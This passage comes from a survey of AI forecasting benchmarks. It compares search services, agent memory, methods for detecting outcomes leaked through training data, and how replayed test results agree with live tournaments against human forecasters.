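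Research outside forecasting offers some support for the missed-information account. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) examines how agents answer questions about collections of documents. It separates agents that never retrieved the right document from those that retrieved it and still answered wrongly, and finds that retrieval becomes the main bottleneck as agents become more capable. The researchers know which document holds the answer in that task, but a forecasting question has no such document, so someone has to decide afterwards which fact was missing.

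*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) instead traces most disagreement between models and markets to past events that the models recall confidently but incorrectly. It also finds that a model does better when it recognizes that it lacks the information. Models answering from memory in ForecastGym all scored worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which is consistent with this. None of the causes ForecastGym's judge could choose covers false memories, so the three-to-one ratio doesn't show how much they contributed once the models had evidence to read.

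ForecastGym's record already allows a more direct test that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion about what mattered. The researchers could give one model the combined results of all four services. If a major cause of the gap is that one service missed facts another had found, the model's score should improve considerably.

### How much the search service matters

The four services returned very different pages for the same searches. Four in five web addresses came from only one of them. Gemini read each service's results separately, and its scores on the last date were:

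| Search service | Brier score | Price per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.212 | $5 |
| Exa | 0.213 | $15 |
| Tavily | 0.218 | $16 |
| Serper | 0.255 | $1 |

The best and worst services are 0.043 apart, while the best and worst of the four ranked models are 0.027 apart. Tao and colleagues conclude that the choice of service can matter more than the choice of model. But most of each gap comes from one poor performer. Without Serper, the services are 0.006 apart, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the models are 0.003 apart. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a poor service can worsen forecasts more than the weakest of these models does.

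Serper's low score may come partly from how ForecastGym uses it. The models read only what the search service returns and cannot open the pages. This is a greater disadvantage with Serper's short Google previews than with the longer excerpts from Tavily and Parallel.

In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 100 difficult factual questions, letting it open pages and changing only the search service. It got 25 right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. The evidence differed more than the scores. Before the agent opened any page, Brave's results supported the right answer on 30 questions, while Tavily's and Firecrawl's each did so on 16. Picking the best service for each question in hindsight would have produced 44 right answers. Some of that apparent benefit would also appear if the same agent tried each question three times with one service,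 because its answers vary from run to run.

Forecasting tournaments have not found a best search service either. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, and the differences among the leading bots were within the noise. But one of the eleven did no research, and its interval still overlapped with that of AskNews, one of the two best search services. The test could not clearly separate searching from not searching, so it would miss smaller differences between services. ForecastGym is more sensitive because it compares scores question by question, and it also finds no clear difference among three of its four services.

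The ranking of the models may also depend on the search service. When the researchers also had all four models forecast from Exa's results, the order changed, and Claude Sonnet 5 came close to the others. With only four models and such close scores, chance could easily have changed the order. But *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of searching for recent news, found much larger changes when it replaced its own search software with each model developer's. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 16 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 42 percent.

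### Notes, rereading and starting again

The researchers tested five kinds of memory with Gemini and Tavily's results. The scores below are averages over all dates, not just the last.

| What the agent had besides the new results | Brier score | Average change between forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, last forecast and its reasons | 0.228 | 4.5 points |
| Last forecast and its reasons | 0.232 | 4.9 points |
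| All earlier results, to reread in full | 0.232 | 5.9 points |
| Nothing | 0.237 | 8.4 points |
| Keyword search over all results so far | 0.241 | 7.5 points |

Only the last two were significantly worse than the standard setup with notes. Using notes worked as well as rereading everything and took about half as much input, 9.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of 19.5 million. Most of the steadiness seems to come from seeing the previous forecast, since removing the notes but keeping that forecast changed little.

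Without memory, Gemini's forecasts moved more than the market's, and in the same direction only half the time. With notes, they moved less than the market's, but in the same direction 59 percent of the time. FutureSim's agents were also less steady without notes.

Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before the Norwegian central bank's September decision, the notes of all four models kept emphasizing softer inflation, and their forecasts of a rate increase gradually fell. The market's forecast rose, and the bank raised its rate.

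### What a two-week batch leaves out

The first batch covers a single fortnight, and 109 of its 150 questions are about sports and culture. All the questions closed within two weeks, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts months ahead. The sample is also too small to show how accuracy depends on the time left. Gemini scored 0.057 better on questions with 10 to 14 days to run than on those with 2 to 5, the opposite of what one would normally expect. But the shorter group had only 21 questions, and they may have been harder.

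A more basic limit is that the forecasters never choose their own searches. A separate language model plans them, so that every forecaster can use the same record. If a forecaster reads that a sales tracker has new figures, it cannot search for them. In FutureSim, running its own searches doubled GPT-5.5's accuracy. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses and other research, also finds that searching in several steps works better than retrieving everything at once.

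ForecastGym's fixed searches therefore probably make agents look weaker against the market than they would with their own tools. Some of the gap may come from the planner rather than the agent, since a capable agent might have found facts that the planner never searched for. Researchers can use the record to test how well a model weighs the evidence it receives, but they need a new batch of open questions to test a new way of searching.

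New models also have to be tested on new batches, because Tao and colleagues rank a model only on questions that opened after its release. A model released in 2027 cannot join the ranking for September 2026, even though the saved evidence will be the same. To compare it fairly with GPT-5.6 Terra, the researchers would have to run both on a later batch, which is possible only while OpenAI keeps the older model available.

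## What the model already knows: testing for outcomes learned in training

ForecastGym's saved searches cannot control for what a model learned in training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in FABench, where the simulated date has to be later than the training data of every model tested.

A model can learn the answer to a forecasting question even if the question never appears in its training data. Suppose a question asks whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the country did, articles from 2024 about layoffs, budgets and elections will mention the recession, and a model trained on them can confidently answer Yes. Even a model that had learned only about the layoffs would have an unfair advantage.

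### Why a stated cutoff is not a guarantee

Most replay benchmarks rely on a model's stated knowledge cutoff. That date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out data that developers collect later, such as users' ratings of answers. Some developers, including Mistral, publish no cutoff.

Paleka and colleagues give an example from the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked the model when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it said it knew of no such meeting. After they added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15. That meeting became official only on November 8.

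They do not treat this as proof of a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the most likely date. An unpredictable event, such as an earthquake, would make a cleaner test. Still, a small change of prompt got the model to produce something its first answer had left out, so asking a model what it knows is a poor way to find its real cutoff.

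A model's release date is a safer limit, because most developers do not change a model's weights after release. Later facts can still enter through the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Using only questions written after a model's release makes testers wait for answers. FABench's median deadline is 62 days, so a tester who started a similar set on release day would wait two months for many of the answers. By then the developer may have released a successor. To compare several models on the same questions, the tester has to start from the newest model's release date. Paleka and colleagues suggest a compromise, a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. However, they note that cutoffs are moving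 closer to release dates, so the buffer may soon save no time.

Benchmarks use different dates to judge which outcomes a model could have learned in training. Tao and colleagues use the model's release date. For Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues use the stated training cutoff, or the release date if there is none. FABench and FutureSim rely on stated cutoffs, and most of the models in FABench were released after its simulated date. FutureSim's best agent, GPT-5.5, has a documented cutoff of December 2025, and Goel and colleagues report that 122 of the benchmark's 330 questions resolve just after that, in January 2026.

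### Telling a model to forget

If models could ignore what they had learned after a given date, testers could use decades of old events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this when instructed to. The study gave nine models 477 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Every model could have learned the answers to about 200 of them, which had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, but not to the rest, which had resolved after the latest cutoff.

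The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked fully, they would do about equally well on both groups of questions. It closed 48 percent of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91 percent for business questions but 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, probably because elections and wars get much more coverage than company results, so models learn them more thoroughly.

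Asking the models to write out their reasoning hardly changed the remaining gap. Models trained to reason at length did worse than the others, with a gap of 0.086 compared with 0.064, even though an automated check found no reference to later information in 98.8 percent of the explanations they wrote under the instruction.

Some violations were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 percent and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified a new member's accession, which it should not have known on January 1. A similar question from after its cutoff asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025. The model estimated a rate of one signature a month and answered 67 percent, but no country signed that month.

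Li and colleagues used human forecasts to check whether the newer questions were harder. Early human forecasts scored almost the same on both groups, 0.232 on the older and 0.243 on the newer. But those people were forecasting as each question opened. A model that fully obeyed the instruction would be forecasting from January 2023, at most 15 months before the older questions resolved but at least two years before the newer ones. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from having to forecast further ahead, rather than from knowing the outcomes of the older questions.

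A smaller comparison avoids this problem. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fall before the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions that neither could have learned, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 compared with 0.21. The comparison covers only two models, but general ability cannot easily explain the reversal. Li and colleagues recommend against using events from before a model's cutoff. They tested only prompts, so methods that remove knowledge by changing the model's weights might work better.

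### Measuring how much a score gained

A common check for contamination compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* shows that this check can suggest contamination where there is none. It scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so they couldn't have memorized the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 relative to the human crowd. They knew more about the background to events near their cutoffs than about the background to later ones. Adding more questions does not separate this legitimate advantage from leakage, because both fade as events get further past the cutoff.

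The paper also gives a formula for how partial knowledge affects a score. Let *h* be the forecast a model would make honestly and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. Leaked knowledge moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the way to the outcome:

*f* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*.

The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − *w*, so the squared error shrinks by (1 − *w*)². If *b* is the honest Brier score, (*h* − *y*)², the score improves by

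*b* × *w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without leaked information and the event happens, so its Brier score *b* is 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, the model forecasts 0.7 and scores 0.09. That improvement of 0.27 is three quarters of what it would gain by knowing the answer. If its forecast without leakage had been 0.9, knowing the answer would have improved its score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore improves scores most on questions with surprising outcomes, which are also the questions that best separate good forecasters from lucky ones.

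To correct a score, the tester needs a reference from outside the replay. One option is a control model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. The control's scores show how performance changes over time without leakage. Here is an example with invented Brier scores:

| | Questions before the tested model's cutoff | Questions after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
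| Clean control | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The tested model's score worsened by 0.04 more than the control's, so leakage improved its score on the older questions by an estimated 0.04. The adjusted score is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. This estimate is valid only if the two models' scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent background knowledge, the method overestimates leakage.

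The other option is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff. Forecasting skill should change gradually with the date of the question, so a sudden drop suggests that the model had memorized outcomes from before the cutoff. This method measures leakage only for questions close to that date.

The researchers tested both methods on leakage they had planted. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for the first copy and omitted them for the second. With one document per question, the first copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the second's, and with 64 it was 0.063 better. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. This roughly matched the formula's prediction, though the formula overstated the gain on the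 hardest fifth.

The size of the jump was less reliable. The gain estimated from it was 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were No, so the model had also learned to favor No. This worsened its forecasts after the cutoff and widened the jump, so adding the jump to a score would have overcorrected it.

The paper found one clear signal among commercial models. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived forecasts by earlier OpenAI models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95 percent interval from 0.057 to 0.124. However, only 60 of the questions came before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller drop that was not statistically significant. The timing of the drop is mildly reassuring for FutureSim because it suggests that GPT-5.5's memory of outcomes ends around the stated date.

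Five models with suspicious before-and-after gaps showed no significant leakage when compared with a matched control. But these tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, so smaller leakage could still decide a close ranking.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that Brier scores jumped by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at each model's cutoff. They used different models and questions, and they did not adjust the scores for the crowd's forecast. Running both analyses on the same questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

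### Checking the explanation claim by claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leakage in the reasons a model gives. Their software splits an explanation into separate claims and searches for the date each became public. A claim counts as leaked if that date is later than the simulated date.

Some claims matter more than others, so the software also estimates each one's effect on the prediction. It shows the model different subsets of the claims and measures how the prediction's score changes when it adds a given claim. Averaged over all the orders in which the claims could be added, this change is the claim's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. If *φ* is a claim's Shapley value, the leakage rate is

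(sum of |*φ*| over leaked claims) ÷ (sum of |*φ*| over all claims).

If three claims have values of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the second is leaked, the rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30 percent.

The researchers also built a forecaster, TimeSPEC, that uses this check to filter its own reasoning.

1. The model searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast with an explanation.
2. The software checks each claim and removes those that are too recent.
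3. If it removed any, the model runs different searches and writes a new explanation, which goes through the same check.
4. A final step makes the forecast from the question and the surviving claims.

They tested three models on 1,942 old questions from Autocast, all of which had resolved before the models' cutoffs. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B:

| Method | Leakage rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
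| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 0.195 |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 |
| Date-limited search | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

With the instruction alone, the three models had leakage rates of 0.2 to 0.6 percent on 827 newer questions whose outcomes they could not have learned, so the check produces few false positives. TimeSPEC also removed most of the leaked claims that came from search, with a modest loss of accuracy.

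The check is much less convincing as a defense against memory, because it covers only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from leaked knowledge even when the explanation contains no trace of it. The results for another model, Kimi K2.5, fit that pattern. Self-review cut its leakage rate from 2.7 to 1.7 percent, but its Brier score stayed at 0.132. Either the removed claims had made little difference, or the model kept using the leaked knowledge without mentioning it.

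Zhang and colleagues argue that TimeSPEC's last step keeps out unchecked knowledge because its prompt contains only the question and approved claims. But a language model performs that step, and its weights still contain what it learned in training, so it could rely more on the approved claims that point toward an outcome it learned. Giving the same claims to a model with an earlier training cutoff could test this.

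### Answering without search

In a simpler, closed-book check, the model answers without search. A model that has learned none of the outcomes should do little better than a constant guess. FABench's best score without search, 55.0 on the Brier Index, is only 5 points above a constant guess, and Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the models appears to have learned the outcomes. In ForecastGym, the late-released GPT-6.1 Sol also scored within the range of models that could not have learned the answers in training.

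Background knowledge makes it hard to define "little better than a constant guess." On Forecast-Dojo, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.650 without tools, far better than the 0.771 for spreading probability evenly. It also picked the right outcome 47 percent of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. A well-informed forecaster can rule out some of a question's options without any news, so the score alone doesn't show whether the modeledge came from background knowledge or from outcomes learned in training.

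A poor score doesn't rule out leakage either. FABench's 55.0 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.203. A model that would score 0.213 without leakage could reach 0.203 by knowing 14 of the 287 answers. Overconfidence can hide even more leakage. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.300 in ForecastGym's closed-book test, though it couldn't have known any outcomes. If a similarly overconfident model knew one answer in six, it would score 0.25, the same as always guessing 50%.

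Memorized outcomes may also have little effect on the average score when most questions concern obscure events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Claude Opus 4.1, with a listed cutoff of March 2025, scored 0.211 on markets that had resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.183 on those that resolved from June 30, 2025. A closed-book check would have shown no sign of memorization in the older set, although the model's training data could have covered all of it.

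Results differed between large and small markets, which the average did not show. Before the cutoff, the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on lightly traded ones, but after it they did worse on the heavily traded ones. This suggests that they remembered some prominent outcomes.

Li, Li and Cong use June 30, 2025 as the boundary for all four Claude models, but three of them have listed cutoffs after that date, so the "post-cutoff" questions for those three include some whose answers they could have learned in training. The paper also lists a cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that is a month after its release, so at least one of those dates must be wrong.

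A closed-book check would be more informative if testers also asked similar questions from well before the model's cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the check can at least detect memorized answers to questions of this kind. If it scores near chance on both sets, the check shows very little. Testers could also give the model a few articles from before the simulated date, since the GPT-4o example suggests that a small change to the prompt can bring out an answer the model did not give at first.

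### Models trained only on old text

A more complete remedy is to train a model from scratch on text written before the simulated date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The researchers also trained each one to follow instructions using examples made from that year's documents, since ordinary examples could have introduced later facts. If the documents are dated correctly, a model with a 2015 cutoff cannot have learned what happened in 2016.

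These models are tiny by current standards, with 1.3 billion parameters each and about 100 billion tokens of training data. In the Hindcast tests, a model more than twice that size did worse than a constant guess even with search, so these models are unlikely to plan searches and weigh evidence as the benchmarks' agents do. Training a large model for each simulated date would avoid that problem but multiply the cost.

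Scores from date-limited models also can't show how well a different model forecasts. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents its models' results as a conservative lower bound on how much is predictable without leakage. That is useful to an economist who wants to know whether news predicts stock returns, but not to someone deciding whether to trust GPT-6 Astra. Small date-limited models would also be poor controls for correcting a large model's score, because a weaker control makes leakage look larger than it is.

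### When training on the past reveals the future

Developers who train forecasters on resolved questions can create this kind of leakage themselves. If the questions come in random order, a model may learn who won an election and then have to predict who will win the earlier primaries. The first answer almost gives away the second, so training rewards the model for remembering instead of forecasting.

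Sorting the questions by date prevents this but creates another problem. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to forecast a year's events from January 1. By the time the model reaches a question about November, it has learned the outcomes of questions from January to October, so it is practicing forecasts only a few weeks ahead, even if the prompt gives the date as January 1. Paleka and colleagues would like a training method that penalizes memorizing events while still rewarding good forecasts, but they do not offer one.

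The developer could collect the model's forecasts for all of the year's questions before updating the model on any of the outcomes. That would preserve the long horizon for one round, but the model would then have been updated on that year's outcomes, so each new round would need a later year.

Such training also moves the model's cutoff later. Forecast-Dojo's training events run to the end of February 2026, so a model trained on all of them may have learned about events up to then, even if its developer's stated cutoff is in 2025. FutureSim would no longer be a fair test of that model, because almost two thirds of the questions resolve in January or February.

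## Live tests, and whether replay scores agree with them

A live test avoids the problem of learned outcomes, because no model can have trained on a result that does not exist yet. It also provides a check on replays. If a replay measures forecasting skill, the agents that do best in it should also do best on questions that are still open.

### How four live tests work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs *ForecastBench* and releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling in templates with data from public databases. One example, from the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether Summer McIntosh will still hold a swimming world record a month later. The institute compares entrants with superforecasters, people with an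 outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

*FutureX* had about 50 questions a week in the spring of 2026, and entrants submit their answers on Wednesdays. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes FutureX's four levels of difficulty, which count for 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the score. Questions in the first two levels come with answer options, and those in the last two are open-ended.

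Prophet Arena uses open prediction markets and gives every model the same evidence, collected in advance. This helps compare how models reason, but *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) points out that agents cannot do their own searches.

Metaculus runs FutureEval in two parts. In the first, it gives the major models one fixed prompt and ranks them on most of its open questions. In the second, it holds tournaments for bots built by outside developers, with a $50,000 season every four months and a small contest, MiniBench, every two weeks. Metaculus also collects forecasts on about 100 questions a season from professionals chosen for their forecasting record.

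### The case for counting only open questions

Each defense in the earlier sections blocks a kind of leak that somebody had already noticed. Researchers published results before they learned that search engines rank old pages using later events and that questions written from news can hint at their answers. These flaws could have affected those results. If a question is still open when the model answers it, the outcome can't leak, even in ways nobody has discovered yet. This is the best reason to treat live testing as the gold standard, as Paleka and colleagues do.

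Live tests also leave less room for choices that favor a particular model. Nobody can leave out the questions that model will get wrong, because the answers aren't known yet. *ForecastBench* adds that developers have a financial interest in exaggerating their scores, and that subtle overfitting to a fixed set of old questions is hard to catch. Even FutureSearch, which develops its forecaster on replays, calls live tournaments "the test of record" because someone else grades the forecasts.

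The main objection to live tests is that they are slow and cannot be rerun, which makes it hard to use them to find out why a score changed. FutureX's organizers return results about two weeks after submission, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it lists a new entrant on its main leaderboard.

Scores from different rounds can also be impossible to compare. In the first week of May 2026, every system listed on FutureX scored zero on the two hardest levels, so none could score above 30. The winner scored 26.4, whereas the second-placed system two weeks earlier had scored 55.2.

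Rankings are more comparable than scores, but they are noisy too. FutureSearch's bot entered eleven MiniBench rounds in a row between June and October. It won three and finished as low as 17th, though the number of bots also grew from 111 to 304 and then 407.

Some of this noise comes from the agents themselves. When Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, it gave some forecasts above 50 percent and others below on 38 percent of the questions. A live test usually records only one run per question. Researchers can't add more runs later, because the same search would return different pages, perhaps including the answer.

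### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Entrants who join ForecastBench in different months answer different questions, so a plain average would reward those who happened to get easy ones. For market questions, the institute measures difficulty by how well the market did. If *f* is the forecast, *m* the market price on the day forecasts are due and *o* the outcome, the adjusted score is

(*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)².

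A negative number means the forecaster beat the market. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.12, and another has 0.05 where the market scored 0.04. The first did better relative to the market, with −0.02 against 0.01, although its Brier score is twice as high.

The institute then converts the average to the 0-to-100 Brier Index. If *A* is the average adjusted score and *C* is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, the index is

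100(1 − √(*A* + *C*)).

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published code and data, calculates the superforecasters' index. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so *A* is −0.0173. With *C* at 0.0769 in August 2026, their index was 75.6.

In the institute's own simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the plain Brier score. The adjusted score still slightly favors forecasters whose sets include many questions that are hard for the market, because forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on those questions.

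The index can also change without any change in the forecasts. The superforecasters made theirs in July 2024, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because *C* rose as the pool gained harder questions. This lowers everyone's index without changing the ranking on any given day, but it makes comparing indexes from different dates misleading.

### Where AI stands against people in late 2026

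FutureEval provides the best record over time, because professionals and bots forecast the same questions in each season that Metaculus compares. The table shows how far a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots.

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
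| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 6.5 |

The points are essentially 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points means the two teams' probabilities were practically the same.

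Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so the lead could easily be chance. The two teams could still differ by several points in either direction, because a gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The last interval in the table is based on that standard error.

People did better in the individual results. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the best bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

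The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, human or machine. The news agency AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won. FutureSearch's standings show a bot called laertes in first place. De Neufville (2026) works with an AI forecasting company but cautioned in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, while the contest was still running, that such successes are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Points add up over the questions, so a bot that answers every question and updates constantly has an advantage over people who forecast in their spare time.

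On ForecastBench, superforecasters still led the best AI system by 70.9 to 67.9 in the April snapshot that Murphy reproduces. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16.

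This comparison is weaker than FutureEval's because the people and the machines answered different questions, two years apart. In August, Cassi's adjusted score on market questions was −0.022 and the superforecasters' was −0.017. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.017, more than three times the gap between the two. The institute says its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

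Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. It applies less to FutureEval, where Metaculus combines forecasts from ten professionals and collects new ones each season.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench gives entrants, including the superforecasters, each market's price from ten days before the deadline. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. So even a test that leaks no information from the future can measure something other than independent forecasting.

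Dominus compared 527 entrants with that price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Without the correction, both did significantly better than the price, and leaving it out is defensible for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis.

### Do replay rankings predict live ones?

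In its article on developing with replays, FutureSearch says it checked replay scores against live tests in the original *Bench to the Future* paper and found that replay rankings "track the rankings produced by forecasting live questions." The article does not give the number of agents or questions, a correlation or a margin of error. In the paper's abstract, Wildman and colleagues say only that replays "can produce results comparable" to live forecasts. Without the figures, readers cannot tell whether the check could have detected a serious disagreement.

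The check also dates from June 2025. The first edition had 299 questions, which Liptay and colleagues describe as easy and correlated with each other. The models were a year older than those on the current leaderboard. Good agreement in that check would therefore be only modest evidence about BTF-3.

FutureSearch's own forecaster ranks first on BTF-3, second of 284 in FutureEval's summer tournament and 19th of 506 on ForecastBench. These rankings place one system among three different sets of entrants, so they don't show whether a replay would rank the other entrants correctly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) has a similar limit. It tested its system on old questions and on open markets, with 250 market questions a night for a week. The live test showed that without search the system did worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent, but it did not compare competing systems.

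Agentic Time Machine, the replay that filters the live web, provides the most informative independent check. Chai and colleagues compared replay scores on 61 old FutureX questions with live scores on 56 new ones from a single week in May 2026. They report a correlation of 0.92 across 11 data points and conclude that the replay is a reliable substitute for live testing.

Those 11 points are separate replay runs of only five methods. Three of the methods ran three times each, and every run of a method shares the same live score. These are the averages:

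| Method | Replay score | Live score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, several agents with different roles | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4, majority vote of five runs | 36.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4, majority vote of three runs | 36.0 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4, single agent | 33.1 | 43.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, single agent | 27.1 | 38.3 |

The correlation between replay and live scores is 0.89, with one point per method. Much of it comes from Kimi K2.5, the only method that uses a different model and the weakest in both tests. Among the four GPT-5.4 methods, the correlation falls to 0.58. The vote of five runs came second in the replay and fourth live.

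The rank correlation between replay and live scores for all five methods is 0.7. Two unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about 12 percent of the time, so five methods are too few to establish much. The live ranking is also fragile. The vote of five runs scored 3.2 points lower than the vote of three, and two wrong answers, one out of eight on the easiest level and one out of fourteen on the next, would account for most of that gap.

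The check still provides some evidence that replay scores agree with live ones. The same methods came first and last in both, and the multi-agent system that won the replay also did well on the public leaderboard, placing fourth, second, first and sixth over four weeks. Its lead over the single agent shrank from 6.4 points in the replay to 3.2 live. The lead would be expected to shrink if the developers had partly fitted the system to the replay, but it could also have shrunk by chance in a single week of live testing.

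### What agreement would and would not prove

If many different agents ranked the same way in live and replayed tests, developers could rely on the replay to choose between them. The agreement would mean any leaks were small or helped all the agents about equally. The scores could still be wrong, because leaks that improved every agent's Brier score by 0.03 would leave the ranking unchanged. Such leaks would also make the agents look better than they should against people and markets, whose forecasts were made at the time and gained nothing from the leaks.

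Chai and colleagues' table shows that a replay can rank methods much as a live test does but give them different scores. All five methods scored between 5 and 11 points higher live than in the replay. The live questions may have been easier, or the filter may have removed evidence that a forecaster should have had. The correlation doesn't help decide between these explanations, because a constant difference between live and replay scores doesn't affect it.

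Agreement between replay and live scores also depends on which agents are compared. Almost any test can separate a weak model from a strong one, as Kimi K2.5 illustrates. Developers more often need to choose between two versions of the same agent, and a high correlation across a wide range of models is weak evidence that a replay can show which version is better.

A low correlation between replay and live scores does not necessarily mean that the replay measures skill poorly, because luck also affects live rankings. Suppose two live rounds rank the same agents with a correlation of 0.7 and differ only by chance. Even a replay that measured skill perfectly would then have a correlation of only √0.7, or about 0.84, with either round. Studies that compare a replay with a live test should therefore also report how well two live tests agree with each other.

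In a better check, researchers would enter a dozen agents, built on several models, in a live round, then replay the same questions with the same agents a few months later. Using the same questions would remove differences in difficulty, and comparing the results question by question would show whether the replay changed the agents' scores, their ranking or both. The models' developers would have to keep the same versions available, and the agents would need the same tools both times.

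### How near-parity fits with 25 percent accuracy

FutureEval's spring season and FutureSim covered much of the same period. The best bots in FutureEval came within 1.25 points of professionals, while the best agent in FutureSim named the right answer to only a quarter of the questions. Improvements in models cannot explain this difference, because FutureSim's agents ran on models about as new as those available to the spring bots, or newer.

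The form of the questions explains much of the difference. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right on average, while FutureSim's agents had to supply a name without being given options, on questions filtered for difficulty. The Agentic Time Machine tests show a similar drop within one benchmark. With the same tools and filter, GPT-5.4 scored 70 and 67 on the two FutureX levels with options, but 13 and 23 on the open-ended ones. The levels also differ in subject and scoring, so the format doesn't explain the whole drop.

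The two results also measure different things. FutureEval measures the performance gap between bots and people, which can be close to zero even if both find the questions very hard. FutureSim measures how often an agent is right, and no professionals took the full test. Metaculus reports that professionals tend to lead by more on numeric and multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no ones, so parity on one format doesn't imply parity on another.

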